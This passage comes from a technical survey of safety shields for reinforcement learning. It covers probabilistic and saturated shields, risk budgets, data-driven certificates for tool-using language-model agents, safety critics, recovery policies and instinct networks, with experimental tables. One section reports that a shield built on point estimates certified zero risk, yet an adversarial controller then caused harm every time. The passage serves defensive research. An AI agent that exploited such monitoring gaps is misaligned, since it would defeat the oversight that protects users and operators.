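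| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

The first three policies meet the limit, so a fully permissive shield must not interfere with them. Suppose the system has gone left and the policy proposes the risky action. The shield has a record of this run, but no information about what the policy would have done on the right.

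If the shield blocks the risky action on the left, it alters the safe policy that is risky only on the left. If it allows that action, it has to block the risky action on the right, because otherwise the policy in the last row would reach the bad state with certainty. But this alters the policy that is risky only on the right, which is also safe. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

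The same fork works for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, for example, one can add an earlier step that fails with probability 0.05, ends safely with probability 0.85 and reaches the fork with probability 0.1. A policy that is risky on one side then fails with probability 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, which meets the limit, and a policy that is risky on both sides fails with probability 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds it.

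Enforcing a probability limit is difficult because the limit applies to all the runs a policy might produce, while a shield observes only one of them. More computing power or a better model would not help, since the shield in this proof already has a perfect model.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep one of the two properties and part of the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible outside the observed run. At each step it computes how much the policy's choice raises the least achievable risk, multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total. It intervenes when the total exceeds the difference between the limit and the least achievable risk at the start. The shield therefore never alters a safe policy, but on the fork it also allows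 the policy that always fails, because each risky action, left or right, adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the allowance.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour outside the observed run. It allows a risky action only after enough cautious choices to keep the total risk within the limit even under that assumption. This makes every policy safe, but on the fork the shield blocks both risky actions.

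A saturated shield lies between these two. It makes every policy safe, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. On the fork, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third lets the policy choose that action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. None of these is more permissive than the others, so the best choice depends on where the task policy needs to take risks.

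Saturated shields always exist, but the existence proof gives no method for computing one. Heck and colleagues approach them by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then going through a log of the task policy's proposed actions. They permit each proposed action if even the worst policy that the expanded shield allows would still meet the risk limit. The order matters because permitting a useless action early can use up risk that a valuable one would need later.

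The online version needs no log in advance. It blocks a risky proposal the first time it occurs and decides at the end of the episode whether to allow it from then on. Updating the shield after every step instead would break the guarantee. In the fork example, the shield would approve the risky action on whichever side the run took, so every run would end in the bad state.

Heck and colleagues ran experiments on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows the results for a greedy policy that pursues reward and ignores safety. In each cell, the first number is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

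| Shield | Corridor, limit 0.1 | Drone (1,859 states), limit 0.2 | Drone (87,000 states), limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| absolute | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.000, 16.0% |
| threshold (additive) | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 91.5% |
| optimistic | 0.101, 20.9% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 96.7% |
| pessimistic | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.000, 16.0% |
| built from a log | 0.100, 20.2% | 0.200, 65.6% | 0.200, 74.3% |
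| built online | 0.100, 20.4% | 0.160, 53.8% | 0.197, 73.3% |

The optimistic, pessimistic and online figures come from simulation, so differences in the third decimal place may be noise. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the absolute one. The two constructed shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more than either. The online one did nearly as well as the one built from a log of a million steps.

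The threshold shield gave inconsistent results. On the smaller drone task it changed nothing and left the risk above the limit. On the larger one it met the limit and was more permissive than either constructed shield. A threshold can therefore work well for a particular policy, but the designer has to measure the combined system to know whether it does.

Constructed shields help most with a policy that repeats itself. With a policy that chose at random, they allowed almost exactly the same share of actions as the absolute shield on both drone tasks, probably because such a policy seldom proposes the same action twice after the same history. Heck and colleagues also tried memoryless shields, which decide from the current state alone. On the smaller drone task, with the greedy policy and a limit of 0.2, dropping the history reduced the share of allowed actions from 65.6% to 23.9%, but on the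 power-management problem the memoryless version was sometimes more permissive. The online shield was fast enough, making about 700 decisions per second in the slowest of the four tasks, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield.

### Letting the policy declare a risk budget

The theorem assumes that a task policy proposes only actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption by having the policy also specify how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The shield checks that each state's share is at least the unavoidable risk there, and that the expected share does not exceed the remaining budget.

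On the fork, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. To take the risk on the left, it assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. If the system goes right, the shield blocks the risky action because the budget there is 0. A policy with the opposite plan assigns the opposite split, so the shield alters neither policy. Taking the risk on both sides would require an average budget of 1, which the shield rejects at the start. Under mild assumptions, the paper proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones.

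An earlier design, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also tracks a risk budget alongside the state but needs a known model. *ProSh* (2025) works without a known model. Its budget limits the expected total cost, and its guarantees are only approximate.

A learner can practise dividing its risk budget during training, but a pretrained network or hand-coded controller that outputs only actions would need an additional component to divide it.

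### Estimating the probabilities from data

Engineers rarely know transition probabilities exactly. If they count 10 gusts in 100 steps, they would estimate the gust probability at 0.1, but the true value could easily be 0.15. A shield that treats the estimate as exact may then exceed its risk limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports such violations in experiments with shields computed from point estimates.

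The usual remedy is a confidence set, a range of probabilities wide enough to contain the true one with, say, 95% confidence. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. Their method recomputes the shield during training as the learner gathers data and the ranges narrow. A robust shield may block the actions that would provide the missing data. An optimistic shield avoids this problem but allows more danger early on. Neither version tracks past risk, so small risks can still add up even when the estimates are right.

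In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) limit the risk of the whole task using only logs of past operation. Their method is for language-model agents that call software tools, where some calls, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. Engineers describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files, mark the unsafe states, and list the possible outcomes of each tool call. The probabilities of these outcomes come from the logs. There is always an action available that hands control to a human and ends the task safely.

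For each combination of a state and an action, the method compares the observed frequencies of the outcomes with every set of probabilities that the data cannot rule out. The permitted distance, summed over all outcomes, is

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) )

where n is the number of observations used, m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action combinations and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 3 outcomes, 200 combinations and 95% confidence, 1,000 observations give β ≈ 0.14. Up to half of this, 0.07, could be probability that really belongs to the most dangerous outcome. Halving the margin takes 4,000 observations.

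The method then works backwards through the task, as in the recursion for p_k, but it uses the worst probabilities in each confidence set and takes the maximum over all permitted actions instead of the minimum. A threshold shield assumes that the policy will act safely later on, whereas this calculation assumes that the policy will choose the most harmful permitted action at every step. The result therefore accounts for small risks that add up over the task. If it exceeds the limit, a search removes permitted actions one at a time until it no longer does.

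The certificate covers every controller that runs behind the shield, so engineers can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The tradeoff is that the shield blocks actions that would be harmless under a careful controller.

The errors in the estimates accumulate over the task. If the logs cover all the relevant combinations, the certified risk exceeds the true worst-case risk by at most an amount proportional to T/√M, where T is the number of steps in the task and M is the number of logged episodes. By this formula, a task twice as long needs four times as many episodes for the same precision. If a combination has too few observations, the method assumes the worst outcome on its list, which makes the shield stricter. The certificate is valid only if that list includes every outcome that can occur.

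### A grid in place of a software agent

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7 × 7 grid whose cells represent the abstract states of a tool-using agent. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner within 16 steps. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Because the true probabilities are known, they could compute the real worst-case risk and compare it with the certificate. Without a shield, the worst possible controller reaches an unsafe cell almost every time.

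Given 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.009. In 40,000 simulated episodes, a controller that sought out the unsafe cells reached them 1.0% of the time, while a competent controller and a random one essentially never did. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 independent sets of logs, the true risk was below both the certified risk and the limit every time.

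To give a guarantee from limited data, the shield forbade 50.5% of the available state-action combinations. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the proof had allowed the use of every observation, but the method has to fix in advance how many observations it will use for each combination and discard the rest. The shield's certificate tightened from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

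The grid test confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about real software, because each grid cell contains everything that affects the next step. A second test used a simulated file system and logs from a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and so certified a risk of zero, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The shield with confidence sets prevented all harm and forbade only 4.2% of the combinations. A simple rule that blocked every combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it forbade 80.2%. The scripted agent completed its task 99% of the time under each of these shields, so the extra safety knowledge made a difference only with a controller that behaved unlike the scripted agent.

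The main assumption is that the engineers' yes-or-no facts include everything in the agent's history that affects what a tool call will do. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the previous state still helps to predict the next one. When they deliberately left out whether the agent had received confirmation, the test flagged 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data. Passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are complete. Engineers can also allow for a small dependence on history, but this raises the certified risk. If the dependence shifts the outcome probabilities by a total of up to 0.01, it can add as much as 0.08 to the certified risk of a 16-step task, which is most of a 0.10 limit.

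In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate a region in which some policy can keep a continuous-state system for a fixed number of steps with high probability. They assume that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features, fit this function to data, and subtract a margin for uncertainty at each backward step. The system needs a smaller safe region to start from.

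Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee holds for a region chosen in advance, so they use one set of data to find a candidate region and fresh data to certify it. Baheri and Wei can use the same logs for both because their confidence sets cover all the transition probabilities at once. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an action certified as safe at one step is safe only if suitable actions follow it. A policy that freely picks any certified action at each step can lose the guarantee, as it can under a threshold shield.

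## Overrides learned from experience

Every shield described so far needs a model of what actions can lead to, even if engineers estimate some of its parameters from data. For many tasks nobody can write such a model. When a robot arm pulls one block out of a pile, its only input may be a camera image, and whether the pile falls depends on friction and contact forces that are hard to predict. Researchers can instead train one network on recorded accidents to recognise dangerous actions, and another to replace them. These shields have no proof of safety, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

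### Safety critics

The network that recognises danger is usually a safety critic. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs with the rule

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's score for action a in state s. The label c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise. E[Q(s′, a′)] is the average score of the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor. For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to that value.

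Suppose that γ is 0.8 and a robot hits a wall after three steps. The state at the wall scores 1. With enough training, the state before it scores 0.8, the one before that 0.64 and the first 0.51. The warning spreads backwards from the violation, much as the losing cells did on the windy grid, but only through experience that the robot has recorded.

Where a probabilistic shield computes the least achievable risk, the critic estimates the risk of continuing with the policies that currently control the robot.

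### Recovery RL

In Recovery RL, the task policy proposes an action a, and the robot executes it if Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise a recovery policy chooses the action. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the robot executes the proposed action. At five steps the score is 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. A 40% chance of a collision at the next step scores 0.32, which also triggers an override. Whether the recovery policy takes over therefore depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would come. With γ equal to 1 the score would be a true probability, but high values of γ made it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

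The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low critic scores. One version is a network that outputs such an action directly. A model-based version learns to predict the next state, then searches for a sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest total score.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on violations that the researchers caused on purpose. For the navigation tasks, a simple controller steered the robot into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, a controller guided the gripper to the target and added random noise once it was close, which often knocked blocks over. Both networks keep learning while the task policy trains. The task policy learns from the actions it proposed, paired with the results of the actions the robot executed. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

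Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, ten times each. In four of them, a point had to move past obstacles or through a maze, and one of these four gave only images as input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more, in one case while another arm swung through the workspace. The researchers counted each method's successes and violations throughout training, added one to both counts, and divided successes by violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best of five earlier methods.

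Four of those five methods used the same critic pretrained on the same data, but they built it into the task policy's training objective and had no recovery policy. The advantage over them therefore comes from separating the two policies, not from extra data. However, a better ratio can come with worse task performance. With the swinging arm, Recovery RL completed the task less often than the next best method.

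The researchers also trained a da Vinci surgical robot to use overhead camera images to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. It was compared with only two others, a learner without safety measures and one constrained learner.

A violation can happen because the critic didn't detect the danger, or because the recovery policy took over but didn't prevent the violation. The table shows how much accident data each task started with, and the percentage of later violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control. Where there are two percentages, the first is for the direct recovery policy and the second for the model-based one.

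| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Later violations with recovery in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83%, 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72%, 58% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95%, 98% |
| Block extraction with swinging arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55%, 27% |
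| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

For most violations in the maze and in plain block extraction, the critic raised an alarm but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Some of those alarms may have come too late, because the figures count a late alarm as a recovery failure. On the surgical robot, every violation happened without an alarm, so improving the recovery policy would have achieved little, while a better critic might have helped a great deal.

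### When recovery fails

Unlike a Simplex fallback, a learned recovery policy is not verified. *SafeExplorer* (2026) measures how often one succeeds by restarting the simulation from each state in which the shield called on recovery and counting how often the robot survives. It compares the full method with a version that has the same recovery policy but lacks the gate that steers the task policy towards states where recovery works. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a weak recovery policy, survived 91.3% of the time with the gate and 70.4% without it. Two other robots with reliable recovery policies survived about 100% and 97% of the time, respectively, with or without the gate. These figures come from one training run per setting, but they show how much the same fallback's success rate can vary with the task policy above it.

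The critic in Recovery RL scores the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so its estimates shift as the task policy learns. *RECREG* (2026) uses a separate safe policy to define which states are safe, and argues that this choice matters when reward and safety conflict. Its definition is closer to the Simplex test, which checks whether the fallback could still save the system.

The task policy and the recovery policy can work against each other even when each does its job. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot with an obstacle directly between it and its target. The task policy drives the robot forward until the critic's score crosses the threshold, the recovery policy drives it back, and the cycle repeats. This sometimes continued even after training had converged. Barrier functions can similarly trap a robot in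 front of an obstacle.

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the task reward when the task policy proposes an action close to the recovery action in a risky state, and a penalty when it proposes the opposite. The ratio of average reward to average safety cost during training was 1.32 for an unshielded learner and 2.56 for the shielded one, and the bonus raised it only slightly further, to about 2.67. When they used the highest reward and cost instead of the averages, one form of the bonus improved the shielded learner's ratio and another lowered it.

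### Handing over when the critic lacks data

A critic can give a dangerous action a low risk score because its training data contained nothing similar, and a threshold on predicted risk then fails to block the action. This is a serious weakness in a shield, since a learner constantly tries new things and its environment may change.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a critic that also estimates how well its data support each prediction. For every state and action, the network outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the uncertainty is

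β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν represents the amount of evidence behind the prediction, while α and β describe how much the training targets vary. Training includes a penalty for strong evidence on predictions that turn out to be wrong. The shield switches to the recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold.

In a task of plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. If the critic outputs m = −1, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 0.6, the predicted risk is only 0.27, but the uncertainty is 0.6, so the shield overrides the action. If ν were 4, the uncertainty would be 0.15 and the shield would allow the action.

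The recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safety, with 200 demonstrations for the USB task and 150 for each of two simulated tasks. The policy trained only on recorded data because experimenting near the edge of failure could damage the robot. The researchers set the thresholds in advance using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

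For the USB task, a Franka robot arm trained for three sessions of three hours with each method. It had to insert the connector without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of a motherboard. In the simulated tasks, a robot pulled the middle block from a stack or fitted a nut onto a peg. Each cell below gives the final policy's success rate, then the number of unsafe events during training.

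| Method | Block | Nut | USB, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 0.67, 270 | 0.52, 450 | 0.71, 56 |
| ordinary critic, risk only | 0.75, 220 | 0.61, 358 | 0.68, 35 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 0.77, 234 | 0.63, 360 | 0.66, 32 |
| SEVI's critic, risk or uncertainty | 0.81, 154 | 0.67, 310 | 0.83, 15 |

All three shields used the same recovery policy, so the table isolates the effect of the uncertainty test. Without that test, the new critic was no better than an ordinary one, but with it, unsafe events on the real robot fell from 32 to 15 and the success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Across the three tasks, the combined rule also led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than a rule that used only uncertainty.

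The unshielded baseline had neither the recorded failures nor the recovery demonstrations, so its 56 unsafe events reflect the lack of both. Each method had only three sessions, so the exact size of the real-robot gains is uncertain.

Shithil and Liu also tested how well the critics recognised attempts that would fail. In familiar conditions, SEVI's critic caught 82% of failing USB attempts. With distracting objects and rearranged cables, it caught 57%, compared with 51% for the ordinary critic, and wrongly flagged fewer safe attempts. Measuring uncertainty therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar states but does not solve it.

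Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several critics and see how much they disagree. This took 8.2 milliseconds per decision on the robot, compared with 2.6 for SEVI. Either would have been fast enough, since the robot acted only ten times a second, so SEVI's better accuracy is the stronger reason to prefer it in this task. Other shields predict outcomes with a learned world model, but Shithil and Liu warn that these predictions can also be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations.

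An override triggered by uncertainty has its own risk, because it gives control to a recovery policy that learned from a few hundred demonstrations, and a state that is new to the critic may well be new to that policy too. SEVI's training keeps the recovery policy close to the demonstrated actions, which should limit wild responses but can't ensure that those actions suit a new situation.

### Instinct networks

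A critic with a recovery policy makes an all-or-nothing choice at a fixed threshold. One network can instead learn both a safer action and how strongly to apply it. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, call this an instinct, by analogy with behaviour that animals inherit and don't have to learn. The instinct stays fixed while the task policy learns, and the two commands mix as follows:

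executed action = m × proposed action + (1 − m) × instinct action

This is the blending formula from the F-16 shield with m in place of 1 − λ, so the task policy has full control when m is 1. In this first version, each component of the action had its own m.

Suppose a small robot's action has a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The task policy outputs (0.08, 0), which means straight ahead. The instinct outputs (−0.04, 0.1) with m = 0.25 for both components. The forward speed becomes 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × (−0.04) = −0.01, and the turning speed becomes 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The robot backs up slightly while turning away.

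In the 2020 study, an agent started at the centre of a square with four no-go areas and had to learn to reach one of four goals it could not see. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best candidates with small random changes, evolved the instinct together with the task policy's starting weights and learning rate. Each candidate's task policy then trained by reinforcement learning, and the candidate lost 10 points of fitness for every step in a no-go area. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, and distance scores closer to zero are better.

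| Agent | Distance score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| evolved policy with evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| evolved policy, no instinct during evolution | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| evolved policy with its instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| random policy with evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| random policy, no instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The agent that evolved without an instinct was just as safe as the one with it. Its evolved starting weights avoided the no-go areas, so the instinct's advantage was in reaching the goals. In a version of the task without no-go areas, agents evolved faster without an instinct, probably because evolution had only one network to optimise.

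The instinct also gave a random policy only partial protection, reducing violations from 75.9 to 33.4. It had evolved beside one policy and did not receive the proposed action as an input. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) changed this design so that one instinct could protect new policies on new tasks. It also replaced evolution with a two-phase procedure that needs less computation.

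In the first phase, a task policy learned to drive a simulated robot to a goal in a world without hazards. The researchers then froze it and added 24 hazard zones in a tight grid, so that the policy often drove into them. In the second phase only the instinct learned, with the reward

r = (1 − hH) · m · r_t · D

The term r_t is the progress made towards the goal in the current step. The label h is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, and H sets the size of the penalty. Because m multiplies the whole expression, the instinct loses reward if it takes control when there is no danger. D scales the result. The researchers chose H = 100 and D = 15 after a search.

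If the robot moves 0.02 units closer to the goal outside a hazard zone, the instinct earns a reward of 0.3 when m is 1 but only 0.075 when m is 0.25. The same movement inside a hazard zone with m = 1 earns −99 × 0.02 × 15 = −29.7. If the robot moves away from the goal inside a hazard zone, progress is negative and the reward becomes positive, which the designers did not intend. This should have been uncommon, because the frozen policy was good at approaching the goal.

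Grbic and Risi then froze the instinct and placed it over a new, randomly initialised policy. In the Buttons task, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight scattered hazard zones. In the Push task, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazard zones and push a box to a goal. The researchers compared this setup with two baselines that had no instinct and were trained with penalties, which they tuned to suit the baselines. One baseline learned each task from scratch. The other had already learned the goal task with hazards, so it had some practice avoiding them. They ran each experiment ten times.

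On both tasks, the learner with the instinct had far fewer collisions during training than either baseline. On Buttons, it had a median of 608 collisions in about 64 million steps. The pretrained baseline kept some of its skill at avoiding hazards, but its collisions still spiked sharply on Push because nothing stopped its exploratory actions.

Final task reward was similar with and without the instinct. In 50 test episodes per task, the baselines scored slightly higher on Buttons because they moved faster. Median scores on Push were about the same, although the pretrained baseline did better in some episodes. The instinct therefore made training safer but did not improve the final policy. Conditions also favoured transfer of the instinct, because separate sensors detected hazards and their readings meant the same thing in every task.

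### Correcting a pretrained policy

If a trained policy performs its task unsafely, engineers can also use it to train a safer one. In *Safety Correction from Baseline*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) train a second agent to imitate a fixed policy as closely as a safety limit allows. The agent minimises the average squared distance between its actions and the original policy's, plus a penalty for violating the limit. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises while the agent remains unsafe, so the agent first learns to copy the original policy and then changes the unsafe behaviour.

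The result is a new policy, not a shield, so no monitor checks its actions once it is in use.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had learned to push a cube to a target along the shortest path. An obstacle now blocked that path. The corrected policy reached the target without touching the obstacle in about 80% of attempts. Two other safe-learning methods stayed below 30% after the same amount of practice, even though they also began by imitating the original policy. The original policy succeeded in about 50% of attempts when an added layer adjusted each action for safety. That layer used a linear estimate of risk and considered only the immediate future, so this comparison is weak evidence about shields that look further ahead.

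In another test, a four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit or leaving its lane, and both agents learned from scratch together. The corrected policy reached a return of 898 after 500,000 steps. Three existing methods did slightly better, with returns of 915 to 944, but needed 10 million steps. The corrected policy also had the lowest safety cost of any method. Each experiment used three random seeds.

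Zhang and colleagues aim for a safe final policy but don't try to make training safe. Their algorithm lets the original, unsafe policy choose about half of the training actions to gather more varied experience. To protect an expensive robot, someone would have to add a shield during training or train only in a simulator.

### Storing past catastrophes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses a table instead of a network, which can generalise but can also forget. Whenever an action causes a catastrophe, the program stores the state and the action, and the shield then masks that action in that state. If the labels are right, the shield never blocks a safe action and the agent never repeats a recorded mistake. Agents can also share the table, so that a whole fleet of cars would avoid repeating one car's accident.

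The test used a grid where lava covered some tiles in some episodes. The agent could not see the lava but received a code for the layout. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and -1,000 for stepping into lava. Over five runs, only the learner with the table converged on the best route. Two versions of a cautious method had fewer accidents, because they hardly moved and so rarely met any lava. When ten agents shared a table, they found the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. In a version with three possible goals, every method without the table learned to stand still.

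The grid suited a table well. A mistake on one tile gave no information about the next, so the other methods could not benefit from generalising. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table would block almost nothing. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a table for known mistakes with a network that generalises to similar ones, but they did not test this.

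A table also needs a more precise label than a critic does. For a car that brakes too late, like Crenshaw's, blocking the last action before the impact wouldn't prevent the crash, so the label must identify the action that made the crash unavoidable. A critic can learn this from the crash alone, since its update rule passes the risk back to earlier steps. For the table, Shperberg and colleagues propose replaying the accident backwards in a simulator or asking human investigators, as in aviation. In their experiments, the environment provided the correct label immediately.

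### Where the violations happen

All these methods need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that an agent must see enough unsafe behaviour to learn safety, but the more of it the agent produces, the less it has protected itself.

One way to collect examples of violations is to cause them under controlled conditions. A person can move a robot gently into an obstacle and stop before anything breaks, which is safer than letting a random policy hit it at full speed. The dataset can also be small. In the block extraction task, Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18 of them. Performance was much worse without this pretraining, so the critic could not make up for it by learning during the task.

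Another option is to train in a simulator, as the instinct studies do. Their collision counts start only when the finished instinct is applied to a new task. Before that, the instinct in the 2021 study trained for 300 rounds of 215 episodes in a dense field of hazards. This approach does not reduce the total number of collisions, but it is worthwhile if simulated collisions do no harm and the simulated hazards resemble the real ones.

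Luo and colleagues train a critic on accident logs from several environments so that a few updates on a small log from a new environment will adapt it. Their method then runs Recovery RL in the new environment. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had lost power in one joint. The critic was trained on four logs from runners with other disabled joints, each with about 400,000 steps and 14,000 violations. It then adapted to the new fault using a log of 40,000 steps, including 2,400 violations.

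Across five simulated tasks, this reduced violations in the new environment by up to half while task performance stayed about the same. The reduction was largest when the faults substantially changed how the robot moved. In simple navigation tasks, training one critic on all the pooled logs worked nearly as well. The method needed some accidents from the new environment. A quarter of the new log was enough for the runner, but performance dropped with an eighth.

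Logs with many accidents make the critic overestimate risk at first, so the shield starts out strict and relaxes as the critic learns from the task policy's normal behaviour. This reduces exploration somewhat, but it is better than starting with a critic that rates unfamiliar actions as safe.

### Who decides what counts as a hazard

Learned overrides remove the need for a hand-written model, but people still define the label, c or h, that marks a violation. In the simulated block tasks, the label comes from a rule about tilt angles. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a separate network to detect collisions from the robot's joint readings. Shithil and Liu use the simulator's internal state in simulation, and force limits, protected areas or human annotations on the real robot. The critic is trained on these labels, including any errors in them.

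The main defence is that a label is much easier to provide than a model. The labeller only has to judge whether something bad has happened, not which actions lead to it or how soon. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels over graded costs for this reason.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that a learned measure can work better than a hand-written one. They compared a critic trained on random exploration with a rule that used the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, information the robot did not normally have. The critic led to more reward and fewer violations. This may be because the distance rule considers only the robot's position, while the critic also considers the proposed action and so can distinguish driving towards an obstacle from driving away. A hand-written rule that included the direction of travel might have done as well.

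A safety critic learns to predict only the harms that its training labels include. The rule in the block task counts tipping a block by 15 degrees as a violation, but not crushing or scratching it while it stays upright. A critic trained on that rule would rate a crushing grip as low risk, and a recovery policy trained on the critic might use such a grip to hold a block steady.

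## How training under a shield changes the task policy

When a shield overrides a policy during training, the reward and next state result from the action the shield executed, not the one the policy proposed. The learning algorithm has to choose which action to credit with the result. This choice affects how well the policy learns, how often the shield has to override it later, and how it behaves without the shield.

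### Four ways to record an override

Suppose a robot close to a wall can accelerate or brake. Its policy accelerates with probability 0.9, but accelerating is unsafe here, so the shield brakes instead, and the robot receives a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step. The table applies them to this example, with a penalty of 2 for an override.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
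|---|---|---|
| naive | accelerate | 1 |
| penalty | accelerate | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| executed action | brake | 1 |
| both | accelerate, and separately brake | −1, and separately 1 |

The naive record treats the shield as part of the environment, so a command to accelerate near a wall makes the robot brake. This is accurate while the shield is on, but it makes accelerating and braking appear equally good, so the policy may keep proposing the unsafe action indefinitely. The penalty record breaks the tie by lowering the reward for the unsafe proposal. The executed-action record correctly describes the effect of braking but contains no information about accelerating, so the algorithm's estimate of its value is a guess.

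The best record to use depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improves a policy using a fresh batch of that policy's own actions. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, and the calculation assumes that each action occurs in the batch as often as the policy chooses it. Recording the executed action violates this assumption. In the example, every recorded action is "brake", although the policy chooses to brake only one time in ten.

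An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose, such as those chosen by an older version of the policy or by a shield. Many of these algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the return expected to follow it, and that value doesn't depend on how the action was chosen. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expected the executed-action record to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones.

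The type of intervention also affects which actions the learner tries. A shield that substitutes random safe actions makes the learner explore more. A fallback controller makes it repeat the fallback's action, and projection makes it repeat actions at the edge of what is safe. Masking doesn't change how the learner explores among the safe actions.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

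Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane, and its state consisted of six numbers. The researchers used PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds. All the shields for a task used the same precomputed safe region, so they differed only in how they intervened.

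No shielded agent violated the safety limits. On the pendulum, nearly all agents, including the unshielded ones, finished training with almost the same reward and no violations in the final test. The quadrotor results varied much more. Averaged over the five algorithms with the naive record, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward than projection or masking, but the order differed between algorithms. With continuous PPO, projection scored −0.31 and replacement −0.39 (closer to zero is better). With TD3, masking was best at −0.16.

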